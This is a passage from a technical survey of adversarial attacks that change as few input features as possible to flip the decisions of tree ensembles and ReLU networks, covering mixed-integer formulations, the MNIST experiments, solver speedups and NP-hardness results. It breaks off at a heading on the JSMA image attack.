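Each leaf also gets a variable l, which should be 1 if x′ reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise. Within each tree these variables add up to 1. At the root, the test decides which side of the tree x′ enters:

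sum of l on the true side = p = 1 − sum of l on the false side

Further down, x′ may never reach the node, in which case both sums are 0 whatever the value of p. The equalities therefore become inequalities:

sum of l on the true side ≤ p ≤ 1 − sum of l on the false side

If p is 1, every leaf variable on the false side must be 0, and if p is 0, every leaf variable on the true side must be 0. From the root down, these constraints rule out every leaf except one, whose variable must then be 1. Only the predicate variables therefore have to be declared as integers. The leaf variables can be declared as continuous between 0 and 1, since the constraints force each of them to 0 or 1, and the solver has fewer variables to branch on.

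One further constraint, the mislabel constraint, makes the decision flip. If the original score is negative and vᵢ is the number in leaf i, it is:

Σ vᵢlᵢ ≥ 0

The objective counts the changed features. Suppose xₖ originally lies between τⱼ and τⱼ₊₁. It has moved below this interval if pⱼ is 1, and above it if pⱼ₊₁ is 0, so feature k adds

pⱼ + (1 − pⱼ₊₁)

to the count. This is 0 if the feature stays in its interval and 1 if it leaves. If xₖ starts below every threshold, its term is just 1 − p₁, and if it starts above them all, the term is p_K. Giving features different costs means multiplying their terms by weights. For the l1 and l2 norms, the constraints stay the same and only the weights on the predicate variables change, while l∞ needs one extra variable and a few more constraints.

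The program's size grows linearly with the ensemble's, and the program can include constraints that keep inputs valid. For instance, when K binary features encode a single category, exactly one of them must be 1. If pᵢ is 1 when xᵢ < 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the constraint Σpᵢ = K − 1 ensures this. Switching the category changes two of these features, so giving each a weight of ½ makes the switch count as one change.

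### A tree solved by hand

Kantchelian and colleagues illustrate the program with a single tree on two features. The root tests x₀ < 2. If true, the next test is x₀ < 1, which leads to leaf 1 (value −2) if true and leaf 2 (value 1) if false. If the root test is false, the next test is x₁ < 1, which leads to leaf 3 (value −1) if true and leaf 4 (value 2) if false. The input x = (0, 3) reaches leaf 1, so its score is −2.

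Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ stand for x₀ < 2, x₀ < 1 and x₁ < 1. Feature 0 starts below both of its thresholds and feature 1 starts above its only one, so the objective is to minimise 1 − p₁ + p₂. The constraints are:

| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
| p₁ ≤ p₀ | a value below 1 is also below 2 |
| l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1 | x′ reaches one leaf |
| l₁ + l₂ = p₀ = 1 − (l₃ + l₄) | root, x₀ < 2 |
| l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ | left node, x₀ < 1 |
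| l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄ | right node, x₁ < 1 |
| −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0 | the decision flips |

With only four leaves, one can set each leaf variable to 1 in turn and work out the cheapest predicate values that go with it:

| Leaf | p₀ | p₁ | p₂ | Score | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

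Leaves 1 and 3 break the mislabel constraint. Leaves 2 and 4 satisfy it with one change, so the minimum is one, and raising x₀ to 1 or more achieves it. (The caption of the paper's diagram gives leaf 3 the value 1 instead of −1, but reaching that leaf takes two changes, so the minimum is the same.)

A real ensemble has too many combinations of leaves to list, so the solver uses branch and bound. It first lets the predicate variables take fractional values, which makes the program easy to solve. The minimum of this relaxed program is a lower bound on the true minimum. For the toy tree it is 2/7, with p₀ and p₁ both at 5/7 and p₂ at 0. The number of changes must be whole, so the true minimum is at least 1, and the flip through leaf 2 needs only 1.

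In a larger program, the solver picks a fractional variable, tries it at 0 and at 1, and solves each branch in the same way. It drops any branch whose lower bound is no better than the best flip found so far. When no branches remain, the best flip is the exact minimum, apart from rounding errors in the solver. If the solver stops early, it still has valid upper and lower bounds on the minimum.

### Changing one feature at a time

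Solving the program can take a long time, so Kantchelian and colleagues also give an approximate method for the l0 count, called coordinate descent. It is the upward greedy search from the five-feature example. Each round changes the single feature that moves the score furthest towards the other class, until the decision flips, so the method gives only an upper bound on the minimum.

Most of the computation goes into finding the best feature to change. The thresholds divide each feature's range into intervals, so the number of single changes worth trying is roughly |f|, the total number of tests in the ensemble. A brute-force search would run all |T| trees on each candidate, which takes O(|f||T| log(|f|/|T|)) steps if the trees are balanced. Symbolic prediction takes O(|f| log |f|). For 1,000 trees with 15 tests each, that is about 59 million steps for brute force and 210,000 for symbolic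 prediction, ignoring constant factors. The speedup grows roughly in proportion to the number of trees.

Symbolic prediction goes through each tree once and follows every branch that an input could take if it differed from x in at most one feature. In the toy tree, x = (0, 3) reaches leaf 1 with no change. Moving x₀ to between 1 and 2 reaches leaf 2 and raises the score by 3, while moving it to 2 or more reaches leaf 4 and raises the score by 4. Leaf 3 would require changing both features, so the method drops that branch. For each leaf that one change can reach, the method records the feature, the interval and the effect on the score. It then combines these records across all the trees to find the feature and interval with the largest total effect. In this example, the best change is to set x₀ to 2 or more, which flips the decision in a single round.

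### Twos and sixes

The 2016 experiment used models that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as 2 or 6, with 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images. Kantchelian and colleagues chose 100 test images that every model classified correctly, and looked for the smallest change to each that would flip a model's decision, under the l0, l1, l2 and l∞ measures.

| Model | Test error | Search for the fewest pixels |
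|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, l1 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression, l2 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Boosted trees (1,000 of depth 4) | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest (80 of depth up to 22) | 0.20% | exact |
| Two groups of 30 linear classifiers | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | greedy |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | greedy |

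The boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest models to flip under all four measures, despite being among the most accurate. The support vector machine (which classifies an input by its similarity to stored training examples) seemed the hardest, but its true minimum could be lower because the greedy searches give only upper bounds. The groups of linear classifiers, whose minima were also exact, were as accurate as the forest but still harder to flip than the trees.

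Logistic regression was easier to flip when trained with an l1 penalty than with an l2 penalty. The l1 penalty concentrates large weights on a few pixels, so changing those pixels has a large effect. All of these results come from one pair of digits, and the researchers tuned the models' settings on the test images to get the best possible model of each kind. The results are good evidence that accurate tree ensembles can be fragile, but weaker evidence about how they rank against other models in general.

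### Training on few-pixel changes

The fast search made it practical to train on adversarial examples. In adversarial boosting, Kantchelian and colleagues attack the current ensemble before adding each new tree. For every training image, symbolic prediction helps find a version with at most 28 changed pixels and as small a margin as possible. They chose 28 because changing so few pixels can't make a 2 look like a 6 to a person. The altered images are added to the originals, with their correct labels, for that round only. Training used more than 11 million altered images over 1,000 rounds, but no round used more than 24,000 images. The trees needed a depth of 6 instead of 4 to keep the error acceptable, and the final test error was 0.20%, slightly lower than before.

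On the hardened model, the exact solver was still exploring new branches after a day on a six-core machine, so the researchers started it from the greedy solution and took the best flip it had found after an hour. By this measure, the hardened model needed more changed pixels than any other model, including the support vector machine. Under l1, l2 and l∞, however, it was significantly easier to flip than the original boosted trees.

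The evidence for the losses in robustness is stronger than the evidence for the gain. The minima for the original trees are exact, so if the solver finds a smaller change that flips the hardened model, that model is easier to flip. If the smallest change it finds is larger, an even smaller one may still exist. The size of the l0 improvement is therefore uncertain, but the solver searched for an hour from a good starting point, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

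Exact solving seems to work best on fragile models. If two changes are enough to flip a decision, the solver only has to rule out single changes, but a larger minimum leaves many more combinations of changes to rule out. The hardened trees were also bigger, with up to 63 tests each instead of 15, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of robustness. A solver that is quick on an ordinary ensemble may be far too slow on one trained to resist attack.

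The losses under the other measures show that robustness to a few large changes does not always extend to many small ones, possibly because the altered training images never included a faint change spread across the whole picture. When a model learns to depend on more pixels, an attacker can make tiny changes to more of them, and their effects add up.

Another option is to train ensembles that are easy to check. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) restricts training so that an attacker can exploit each feature in at most one tree, which for the l0 count means that no two trees may test the same feature. The attack on the ensemble then splits into separate attacks on its trees, and choosing among them resembles the knapsack problem from the spam filter. The paper gives a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for this problem, whose running time depends on the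 size of the numbers involved. The algorithm checks models up to a hundred times faster than existing methods check ordinary boosted ensembles, but it only works on models trained under this restriction.

### Faster exact and repeated solving

Solvers and formulations have improved since 2016. Khouna and colleagues compare a newer MILP with an encoding in true/false clauses and with constraint programming, which works directly with logical rules. Their constraint program has one integer variable per numerical feature, which records the interval containing the feature's value, and rules such as "if x′ reaches this leaf, feature 4 must be in interval 3 or higher". All of these methods guarantee the exact minimum if they finish.

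In the standard test, with 100 trees of depth 5 and ten datasets of 5 to 57 features, the MILP and the constraint program both finished within 15 minutes on more than 99% of inputs. Most of the tests used the l1 norm. For forests that average their trees' confidence scores, the median time per input across datasets ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds for the constraint program and from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for the MILP. The constraint program was also faster on every dataset when minimizing the number of changed features. For forests that use simple majority votes, the true/false encoding was usually fastest. Further tests went up to 500 trees of depth 5, or 100 trees of depth 8.

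Evaluating a model may require thousands of these searches. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) noticed that attacks on a given ensemble keep changing the same features. In two datasets that they examined closely, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the adversarial examples. Their method runs a few hundred searches to find the commonly changed features, then holds all the others fixed. This removes the branches that the fixed values make unreachable and leaves a much smaller program.

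Any flip found in the smaller program is also a flip of the full ensemble. If the smaller program has no solution, a flip may still exist, because it may require changing one of the fixed features. This happened in 6.4% of searches on average. A "mixed" version runs the full search whenever the smaller program fails or times out, so it finds a flip within the permitted distance whenever the full search would. It doesn't guarantee the nearest flip, because it stops once the smaller program finds any flip. Cascioli and colleagues measured distance by l∞, but the pruning doesn't depend on the measure. For l0, the smaller program would give an upper bound on the minimum number of changed features, which could serve as a starting point for the full solver.

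The tests covered ten datasets with 33 to 784 features and up to 10,000 inputs each. On boosted ensembles of 50 trees with depth 4 to 6, the mixed version made the 2016 MILP between 1.6 and 5.5 times faster. For MNIST, the time to process 10,000 images fell from 20 minutes to under 4. Random forests were harder to solve. With only 25 trees of depth 10, the full MILP hit a six-hour limit on six of the ten datasets, and the mixed version also hit it on some of those.

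### Compiling a forest into a circuit

Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, convert a majority-vote forest into a logical circuit. They can then use the circuit to find, for any input, the exact minimum number of changes that flips the decision and every set of changes of that size that flips it. Most of the computation happens once per model instead of once per input.

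The encoding first represents each tree as a formula that is true for the inputs the tree assigns to a given class. A sorting network, which is a fixed arrangement of comparators, then counts the votes. Each comparator takes two values and puts the larger first. For true/false values, the larger is "A or B" and the smaller is "A and B". With eight trees and two classes, the network moves the true values to the front, so its fourth output is true exactly when at least four trees vote for the class. Four votes are enough because a tied input belongs to both classes. With more than two classes, the encoding compares the votes for each pair of classes.

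This takes seconds, but finding minimum changes requires a more restricted circuit, a decision graph that never tests a feature for values that earlier tests have ruled out. Converting to this form is the slow step, and Ji and Darwiche have no useful bound on how long it can take.

For a particular input, the restricted circuit yields a formula called the complete reason, which combines some of the input's own feature values using "and" and "or". An example with a single tree shows how it works. A classifier predicts that Susan, who is over 55, overweight and has blood type A, is susceptible to a disease. The complete reason is:

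age 55 or over AND (blood type A OR overweight)

Working upwards through this formula gives the minimum number of changes. A single feature value takes one change to break. An "and" takes as many changes as whichever of its parts needs fewer, because breaking either part is enough. An "or" takes the sum of the changes for its parts, because both must fail and, in these circuits, they never share a feature. Susan's minimum is therefore the smaller of 1 and 1 + 1, and changing her age alone reverses the prediction. Changing her blood type and weight together is also subset-minimal, but it takes two changes.

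The complete reason shows which features to change but not always what to change them to. If Susan had normal weight and blood type O, the prediction would flip, but it wouldn't if she were underweight with type AB. To list every way to flip the decision with the fewest changes, Ji and Darwiche use a more detailed formula that also records which other values would keep the decision the same.

They tested forests of 9 to 100 trees, with a maximum depth of 4, on 19 datasets with 4 to 34 features. Building the restricted circuit took between half a second and 53 minutes per class. The slowest build was for a forest with only 25 trees and 13 features, so the number of trees is a poor predictor of build time. Once the circuit was built, finding all the smallest changes that flip a decision took less than 4 seconds per decision on average for every dataset. The average size of the smallest change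 ranged from 1.0 to 1.9 features. A MILP would have to be solved again for each input, and each run returns only one minimum change, but it also handles boosted trees and has been solved for much larger ensembles.

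## ReLU networks: why the minimum is hard to find and to approximate

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and applies a function to the total. In a ReLU network this function is relu(z) = max(0, z), so a hidden unit outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The output unit's total is the score, and its sign gives the decision. As long as no hidden unit switches between these two cases, the network behaves like a linear model, for which sorting the gains finds the minimum change. Switching makes the problem hard because it lets a network with enough ReLU units reproduce any logical condition on the inputs.

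### Logic gates from ReLU units

Barceló and colleagues build the three basic logic gates as follows, for inputs that are either 0 or 1:

- NOT x is relu(1 − x).
- x₁ AND … AND xₘ is relu(x₁ + … + xₘ − (m − 1)), which is 1 if all m inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.
- x₁ OR … OR xₘ is false only when every input is false, so NOT and AND gates can express it. Merging those gates gives relu(1 − relu(1 − x₁ − … − xₘ)).

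Every gate outputs exactly 0 or 1, so its output can serve as the input of another gate. A circuit of such gates becomes an ordinary layered network by adding a unit to copy the value across wherever a wire skips a layer, and a connection of weight 0 wherever two units in neighbouring layers have no wire between them. The output unit computes 2x − 1, where x is the circuit's output, which is positive for "true" and negative for "false". The translation takes polynomial time, so a question that is hard for logical circuits is also hard for ReLU networks.

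### The vertex cover reduction

A vertex cover of a graph is a set of vertices that touches every edge. Deciding whether a graph has a vertex cover of at most k vertices is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues translate this problem into a minimum-change problem. They make one Boolean feature per vertex, with 1 meaning that the vertex is in the set, and write the condition for a cover as a formula:

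for every edge (u, v): x_u OR x_v

They then turn the formula into a ReLU network and start from the input in which every feature is 0. This input represents the empty set, which covers no edges, so the network outputs "false". Flipping the decision means switching on features until they form a vertex cover. The smallest set of features that flips the decision is therefore a smallest vertex cover, so a fast algorithm for finding the fewest changes would also find a smallest vertex cover quickly.

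Translating the formula gate by gate gives a network with several layers. A single hidden layer is enough, although the paper doesn't use this shortcut. Give each edge one hidden unit that computes relu(1 − x_u − x_v), which is 1 if the edge is uncovered and 0 if it is covered, and let the score be:

½ − (the sum of the hidden units)

The score is positive only if every edge is covered. For a triangle with vertices A, B and C, the network has three features and three hidden units:

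| Features changed to 1 | Unit AB | Unit BC | Unit CA | Score | Decision flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2.5 | no |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | no |
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |

By symmetry, changing B or C alone does no better than changing A alone, so the minimum is two changes. The minimum is easy to see on a triangle, but no known polynomial-time algorithm finds it for every graph.

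### From edges to larger sets

Vertex cover is easy to approximate within a factor of 2. A simple algorithm picks an uncovered edge, adds both of its ends to the set, and repeats until every edge is covered. Any cover must contain at least one end of each chosen edge, and no two chosen edges share an end, so the result is at most twice as large as the smallest cover. The vertex cover reduction therefore can't rule out an algorithm that always comes within a factor of 2.

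Set cover gives a stronger barrier. (The rest of this derivation does not come from the cited papers.) Make one feature for each set and one hidden unit for each element e, which computes:

relu(1 − the sum of the features whose sets contain e)

The score is again ½ minus the sum of the hidden units, and every feature starts at 0. The decision flips exactly when the changed features cover every element, so the minimum change is a smallest cover. With m elements, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor much better than ln m unless P = NP. For networks of this form with Boolean inputs, greedy search comes close to that limit. Each change raises the score by the number of newly covered elements, so choosing the largest rise is the greedy algorithm for set cover.

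The construction also works for continuous inputs. If no feature containing some element e has changed, the hidden unit for e still outputs 1. Other units can't offset this because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the score is at most −½ whatever values the changed features take. The features changed in any flip must therefore form a cover, and setting those features to 1 is enough to flip the decision. Allowing fractional values does not reduce the number of features the attacker must change.

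### What the published results cover

Separate results show that choosing the support and choosing the new values are hard. The proof by Barceló and colleagues covers only the support, because its features are Boolean. With continuous inputs, choosing the values is hard even when the support is known. Verification is the task of deciding whether any input within given limits produces a given kind of output. If the limits fix all but a few features, the task is to decide whether changing those few can flip the decision. Verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks, a result that *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) credits to Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) and to Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange (2021).

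The problem stays in NP even with continuous inputs. A "yes" answer needs a short certificate, and Sälzer and Lange use a list of which hidden units are on and which are off, because an input with endless decimals would be too long. Given that list, the network is linear, so a linear program can find suitable input values in polynomial time. To handle a budget of k changes, the certificate only needs to name the k features as well.

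Artelt and colleagues also report a result by Lily Weng and colleagues (2018) on approximating the smallest l1 distance to a flip. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, that is, noticeably below ln n, for a network with n neurons. Set cover has a similar barrier, but the result doesn't automatically hold for the smallest number of changed features, because the change with the smallest l1 distance may not change the fewest features. In the triangle network, setting all three features to 0.42 flips the decision with a total change of 1.26, while changing only two features takes a total of more than 1.5. The l1 minimum therefore changes three features, although the l0 minimum is two.

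Papers on sparse attacks often cite a 1997 paper by Geoffrey Davis, Stéphane Mallat and Marco Avellaneda for the claim that finding the fewest changes is NP-hard. That paper is about sparse approximation, which means reproducing a signal as closely as possible by adding up a few waveforms from a large dictionary, and it proves nothing about classifiers. Both problems minimise a count of non-zero entries, but this alone doesn't make a problem hard, because sorting is enough to find the fewest changes for linear classifiers. A sparse approximation has to match every part of the signal at once, whereas flipping a two-class linear classifier only requires moving one score across a threshold. For neural networks, the appropriate citation is the proof by Barceló and colleagues.

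Artelt and colleagues prove what looks like the strongest result. They study the weighted sum of a loss and a cost, where the loss is the squared distance between the network's output and a target. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total within a factor of 2^p(n) of the lowest possible, where n is the number of units and p is any polynomial. This holds for networks with one hidden layer and Boolean inputs, and similar proofs cover additive tree models and nearest-neighbour models.

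| Result | Inputs | What the algorithm must minimise or decide | What no fast algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barceló and colleagues | Boolean | number of changed features | the exact minimum |
| Katz and colleagues | continuous | whether any permitted input has a given output | a correct answer |
| Weng and colleagues | continuous | l1 distance | a factor noticeably below ln n |
| Set cover network | Boolean or continuous | number of changed features | a factor noticeably below ln m |
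| Artelt and colleagues | Boolean | loss plus weighted cost | a factor of 2^p(n) |

### When a flipped input is already known

For most trained classifiers, it is easy to find some change that flips the decision, and the practical problem is to find one that alters few inputs. Does the theorem, with its exponential factor, still apply in this case?

The proof starts from a 3-SAT formula. Each variable gets two input features, one for "true" and one for "false", and all features start at 0. One hidden unit per clause outputs a large number M if the clause is not satisfied. One hidden unit per variable outputs M if both of the variable's features are on. The network's output is the sum of these units. It equals the target, 0, if the input satisfies the formula, and is at least M if it doesn't.

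Let C be the highest possible cost of a change. Artelt and colleagues set M to √(2^p(n) × C) + 1. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the loss can be 0, so the lowest possible total is at most C. An algorithm with the supposed guarantee must then return a total of at most 2^p(n) × C, which equals (M − 1)². Any input with a non-zero output has a loss of at least M², so the algorithm must return an input with output 0, which gives a satisfying assignment.

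This argument doesn't depend on how many features change. An algorithm that returned any input with output 0, however many features it changed, would solve 3-SAT just as well. The hardness therefore comes entirely from the difficulty of finding any flip, as in the 3-SAT proof for tree ensembles. M determines the size of the factor. For a network with 100 units and a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, M would be around 10¹⁶, far larger than the weights of a trained network.

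Once a flipped input is known, no barrier this large can remain to approximating the minimum number of changed features. Let n now be the number of features. The known flip changes at most n features and the minimum is at least 1, so the known flip is within a factor of n of the minimum.

A good deal of difficulty does remain, as another derivation shows. Take a formula ψ with v variables that is false when all of them are 0, and add N further features z₁ to z_N. Build a ReLU network that computes:

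ψ(x) OR (z₁ AND … AND z_N)

All features start at 0, and switching on all N z features always flips the decision. If ψ is satisfiable, at most v changes are enough; otherwise, the minimum is exactly N. With 100 variables and a million z features, an algorithm that always came within a factor of 9,999 of the minimum would return at most 999,900 changes if ψ was satisfiable and at least a million if it wasn't, so its output would reveal whether ψ was satisfiable. Making N a higher power of v raises this factor. For any fixed ε > 0, guaranteeing a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard, even when a flipped input is already known. So for ReLU networks in general, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor much better than the trivial n. The weaker logarithmic limit applies to simpler networks, such as those built from set cover.

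Even a subset-minimal change can be hard to find. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues use a formula of the form φ(x) OR (x₁ AND … AND xₙ) to prove a related result about inputs that fix a decision, and the same formula works for flips. Suppose φ is false when all features are 0 and when all are 1. Starting from all zeros, changing every feature flips the decision. This is the only flip if φ is unsatisfiable, but if φ is satisfiable, some smaller set also works, so changing everything is not subset-minimal. An algorithm that always found a subset-minimal change would therefore decide whether φ is satisfiable. Removing features one at a time still leads to such a change, but for a network, checking whether the remaining features can flip the decision is itself NP-complete.

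Bassan and colleagues also consider the case where the new values must come from a dataset. For a single input, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a bounded approximation factor unless P = NP, even if the dataset has only one example. This is again because finding any flip is already hard. Approximation becomes possible when the goal is a single set of features that changes the decision often enough on average across the dataset. If the features are independent, each added feature helps less as the set grows, much as in set cover. Greedy search then finds a set that is larger than the minimum by at most a factor of roughly the logarithm of the dataset's size.

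### Small budgets and deep networks

In practice, people usually care about small values of k. With Boolean inputs and a fixed k, an algorithm can try flipping every set of at most k features, which takes about nᵏ runs of the network. That is polynomial in n, but it quickly becomes slow as k grows.

Some networks allow a much better method. In a vertex cover network, at least one end of every edge must be in the cover, so the search can pick an uncovered edge and try adding each end in turn. Repeating this for up to k steps creates at most 2ᵏ branches, or about a thousand for k = 10, regardless of the graph's size. If each element of a set cover problem belongs to at most r sets, the same method creates at most rᵏ branches. Without such a limit, there is probably no comparable shortcut, as with majority-vote tree ensembles.

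Continuous inputs add a search over values for each set of features. When a set of k features can vary, a layer of N units divides their possible values into at most about Nᵏ regions and is linear on each. Every later layer can divide those regions again, so with L layers an algorithm may have to solve a linear program for each of about N^(kL) regions. This number is polynomial in N if k and L are fixed, but it grows quickly with depth. Even with one free input, two units per layer can double the number of linear pieces at every layer, which gives over a billion pieces after 30 layers.

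Barceló and colleagues prove that network depth also affects how hard the problem is for Boolean inputs. The hardness proofs already work for networks with a few layers, so standard complexity classes don't distinguish between shallow and deep networks. Barceló and colleagues therefore treat k as a small parameter and use a hierarchy of finer classes, W(Maj)[1], W(Maj)[2] and so on. These classes are defined using circuits of majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Higher classes allow deeper circuits.

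For a network with 3t + 3 layers, the budget-k question is at least as hard as every problem in class t and no harder than class 3t + 7. The question is therefore in class 10 for 6 layers (t = 1) and at least as hard as every problem in class 11 for 36 layers (t = 11). If each class is strictly larger than the one below it, as researchers assume, the question is strictly harder for 36 layers than for 6.

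A small k doesn't remove the difficulty that depth adds. The theorem applies only to large differences in depth, so it doesn't show whether 12 layers are harder than 6. It also assumes that the number of digits in each weight is at most logarithmic in the number of neurons. That restriction seems mild, since trained networks usually store their weights with limited precision.

### The fewest inputs that fix a decision

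The reverse problem is to find a sufficient reason, which is a set of features such that fixing them at their current values guarantees the current decision, whatever values the other features take. In the triangle network with every feature at 0, holding A and B at 0 is enough because the edge between them stays uncovered, but holding only A at 0 isn't, since switching on B and C would flip the decision.

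Finding a smallest sufficient reason is harder than finding a minimum change. The question is whether there is a set of at most k features such that, for all values of the others, the decision stays the same. The budget-k question for flips has only the "there is" part. Problems that combine "there is" with "for all" in this way make up a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is strictly larger than NP. Barceló and colleagues prove that the sufficient-reason question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks. Even checking whether a proposed set is sufficient is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

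The two kinds of set are nevertheless linked by hitting-set duality. Call a set of features a flipping set if changing some or all of them can flip the decision. A set is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every flipping set. If it shares no feature with some flipping set, changes to that flipping set can flip the decision while the original set stays fixed, so the original set is not sufficient. Conversely, if a set is not sufficient, changing only features outside it can flip the decision, and those features form a flipping set that shares no feature with it. In the triangle, the smallest flipping sets are {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, and the same three pairs are the smallest sets that share a feature with all three.

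Duality also gives lower bounds on the minimum change. Every flipping set must share a feature with every sufficient reason, so if there are r sufficient reasons and no two share a feature, any flip changes at least r features. In a vertex cover network, the two ends of any edge form a sufficient reason, so the minimum is at least r if the graph has r edges with no shared ends. This bound can be too low. In the triangle, every two edges share an end, so the bound is 1, but the minimum is 2.

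### Complexity by model type

Artelt and colleagues collected the known results for each type of model in January 2026. Most of them assume Boolean features. The main entries, with the result for trees and diagrams in the last column taken from Barceló and colleagues, are:

| Model | Fewest changes that flip the decision | Fewest inputs that fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial | polynomial |
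| Decision tree or free decision diagram | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Nearest neighbours, Boolean features | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| ReLU network | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ensemble of linear models | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ensemble of decision diagrams | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The problem has the same complexity for an ensemble of ReLU networks as for a single one, because a larger ReLU network can represent the ensemble. Audemard and colleagues studied nine kinds of question about a classifier, including finding the closest input with a given label. All nine can be solved in polynomial time for decision trees, but unless P = NP, none can be for networks of threshold units or for binarized networks, whose weights and signals between blocks are all 1 or −1.

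Artelt and colleagues list the search for the fewest fixing inputs in decision trees as polynomial. Barceló and colleagues prove this problem NP-complete, which contradicts the entry unless it refers to subset-minimal sets. Artelt and colleagues also list flips as polynomial for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the score. The vertex cover network is monotonic, so unless P = NP, this entry can't refer to the fewest changes either. Subset-minimal changes are easy to find in a monotonic model. An algorithm can set every feature to the value that most favors the flip, then restore the original values one at a time, skipping any that would undo the flip.

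Realistic restrictions can make an easy case hard. If a second model must also accept the changed input as plausible, finding the fewest changes becomes NP-complete even for linear models and decision diagrams, at least when the second model may be a ReLU network. Artelt and colleagues found very few results for such restrictions and none for methods that account for cause and effect.

### Neural additive models

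One way round the hardness is to use a network that doesn't let features interact. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up their outputs:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Bassan and colleagues show how to find a provably smallest sufficient reason for such a model when each feature may vary within a limited range. They first estimate the largest drop in score that changing each feature could cause. A verifier tests whether fᵢ can fall below a given value, and repeated halving narrows the answer to a small interval. Once the intervals no longer overlap, they sort the features by drop. They then hold fixed the features with the largest drops and use binary search to find how many are needed. This search takes about log n queries to the full model.

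The paper compares this with greedy removal, which finds only a subset-minimal set. The version of greedy removal that orders features by their estimated sensitivity did best:

| Dataset | Smallest set: average size and time | Greedy removal: average size and time |
|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 seconds | 16.3 features, 637 seconds |
| CREDIT | 3.8 features, 133 seconds | 3.8 features, 408 seconds |
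| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 seconds | 9.5 features, 250 seconds |

The verifier is essential here. Testing 1,000 evenly spaced values per feature instead took only 5 to 7 seconds, but only 31% of the resulting sets for CREDIT and 25% for FICO HELOC really fixed the decision. A narrow dip between two sampled values can cause such an error.

The same ranking gives a provably smallest flipping set, although the paper doesn't compute one. As for a linear model, an algorithm changes the features with the largest drops first and stops when their total exceeds the margin. If the intervals are too wide to tell whether the total exceeds the margin, the verifier has to narrow them further. In the linear example with gains of 7.2, 3, 3, 2 and 1 and a margin of 9, flipping the decision takes two features, but fixing feature 1 is enough to preserve it, because the other four can gain at most 9 in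 total, which doesn't exceed the margin.

This tractability is lost when features interact, even in simple ways. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher et al., 2026) studies models that add up small networks with several inputs each. For these models, finding a smallest sufficient reason is again Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even when the number of inputs per small network is capped at a constant. The vertex cover network is also a model of this kind, since its score is a constant minus one two-input term per edge. Finding the fewest changes that flip the decision is therefore NP-hard even when features interact only in pairs.

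Refaeli and colleagues recover efficient algorithms when interactions are sparse, or when they replace sufficiency with a stricter condition that gives each small network its own copy of any shared feature. In their example, a feature x₂ appears in two small networks. If x₂ is 0 they output −2 and 3, and if it is 1 they output 3 and −2, so the total is 1 either way and the decision does not change. With separate copies, both could output −2, for a total of −4, and the test would fail. A set that passes the stricter test is always sufficient, but the smallest such set may be larger than the smallest sufficient set. On nine benchmarks, their methods found much smaller sets than earlier algorithms did, and the models were much more accurate than purely additive ones.

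### Hardness and trained networks

The networks in these proofs are artificial. Their weights encode a graph or a formula, and the starting input is usually all zeros. Nobody has shown that training on photographs or loan records produces networks that encode hard problems of this kind. Even in an artificial network, finding the minimum may be easy if the encoded graph is easy to solve. For instance, if the graph has no cycles, a simple pass from the leaves inwards finds a smallest vertex cover.

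Exact solvers found the minimum change for many trained tree ensembles, even though that problem is also NP-complete. Practical verifiers likewise settle many questions about trained ReLU networks, though not about the largest ones. Worst-case theory can't predict which trained networks will be solvable in practice. Artelt and colleagues therefore call for more work on average cases, and for formal results on how close common heuristics come to the optimum when features are continuous.

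Unless P = NP, any polynomial-time attack that handles all ReLU networks must sometimes miss the minimum, in the worst case by a factor close to the number of features. The attack may get much closer on every network that people train, but its output alone can't prove that. Unless NP = coNP, some true claims that k changes can't flip the decision have no short proof.

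## Greedy pixel selection in image classifiers: JSMA, Carlini-Wagner and CornerSearch

Finding the exact minimum number of changes is NP-hard for neural networks, so attacks on image classifiers rely on rules of thumb. Three attacks from 2015 to 2019 choose pixels greedily. JSMA starts from the original image and gradually changes more pixels. Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack starts by letting every pixel change, then removes pixels from the set it may change. CornerSearch tests each pixel alone and combines the most effective changes.

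### JSMA: adding pixels in pairs

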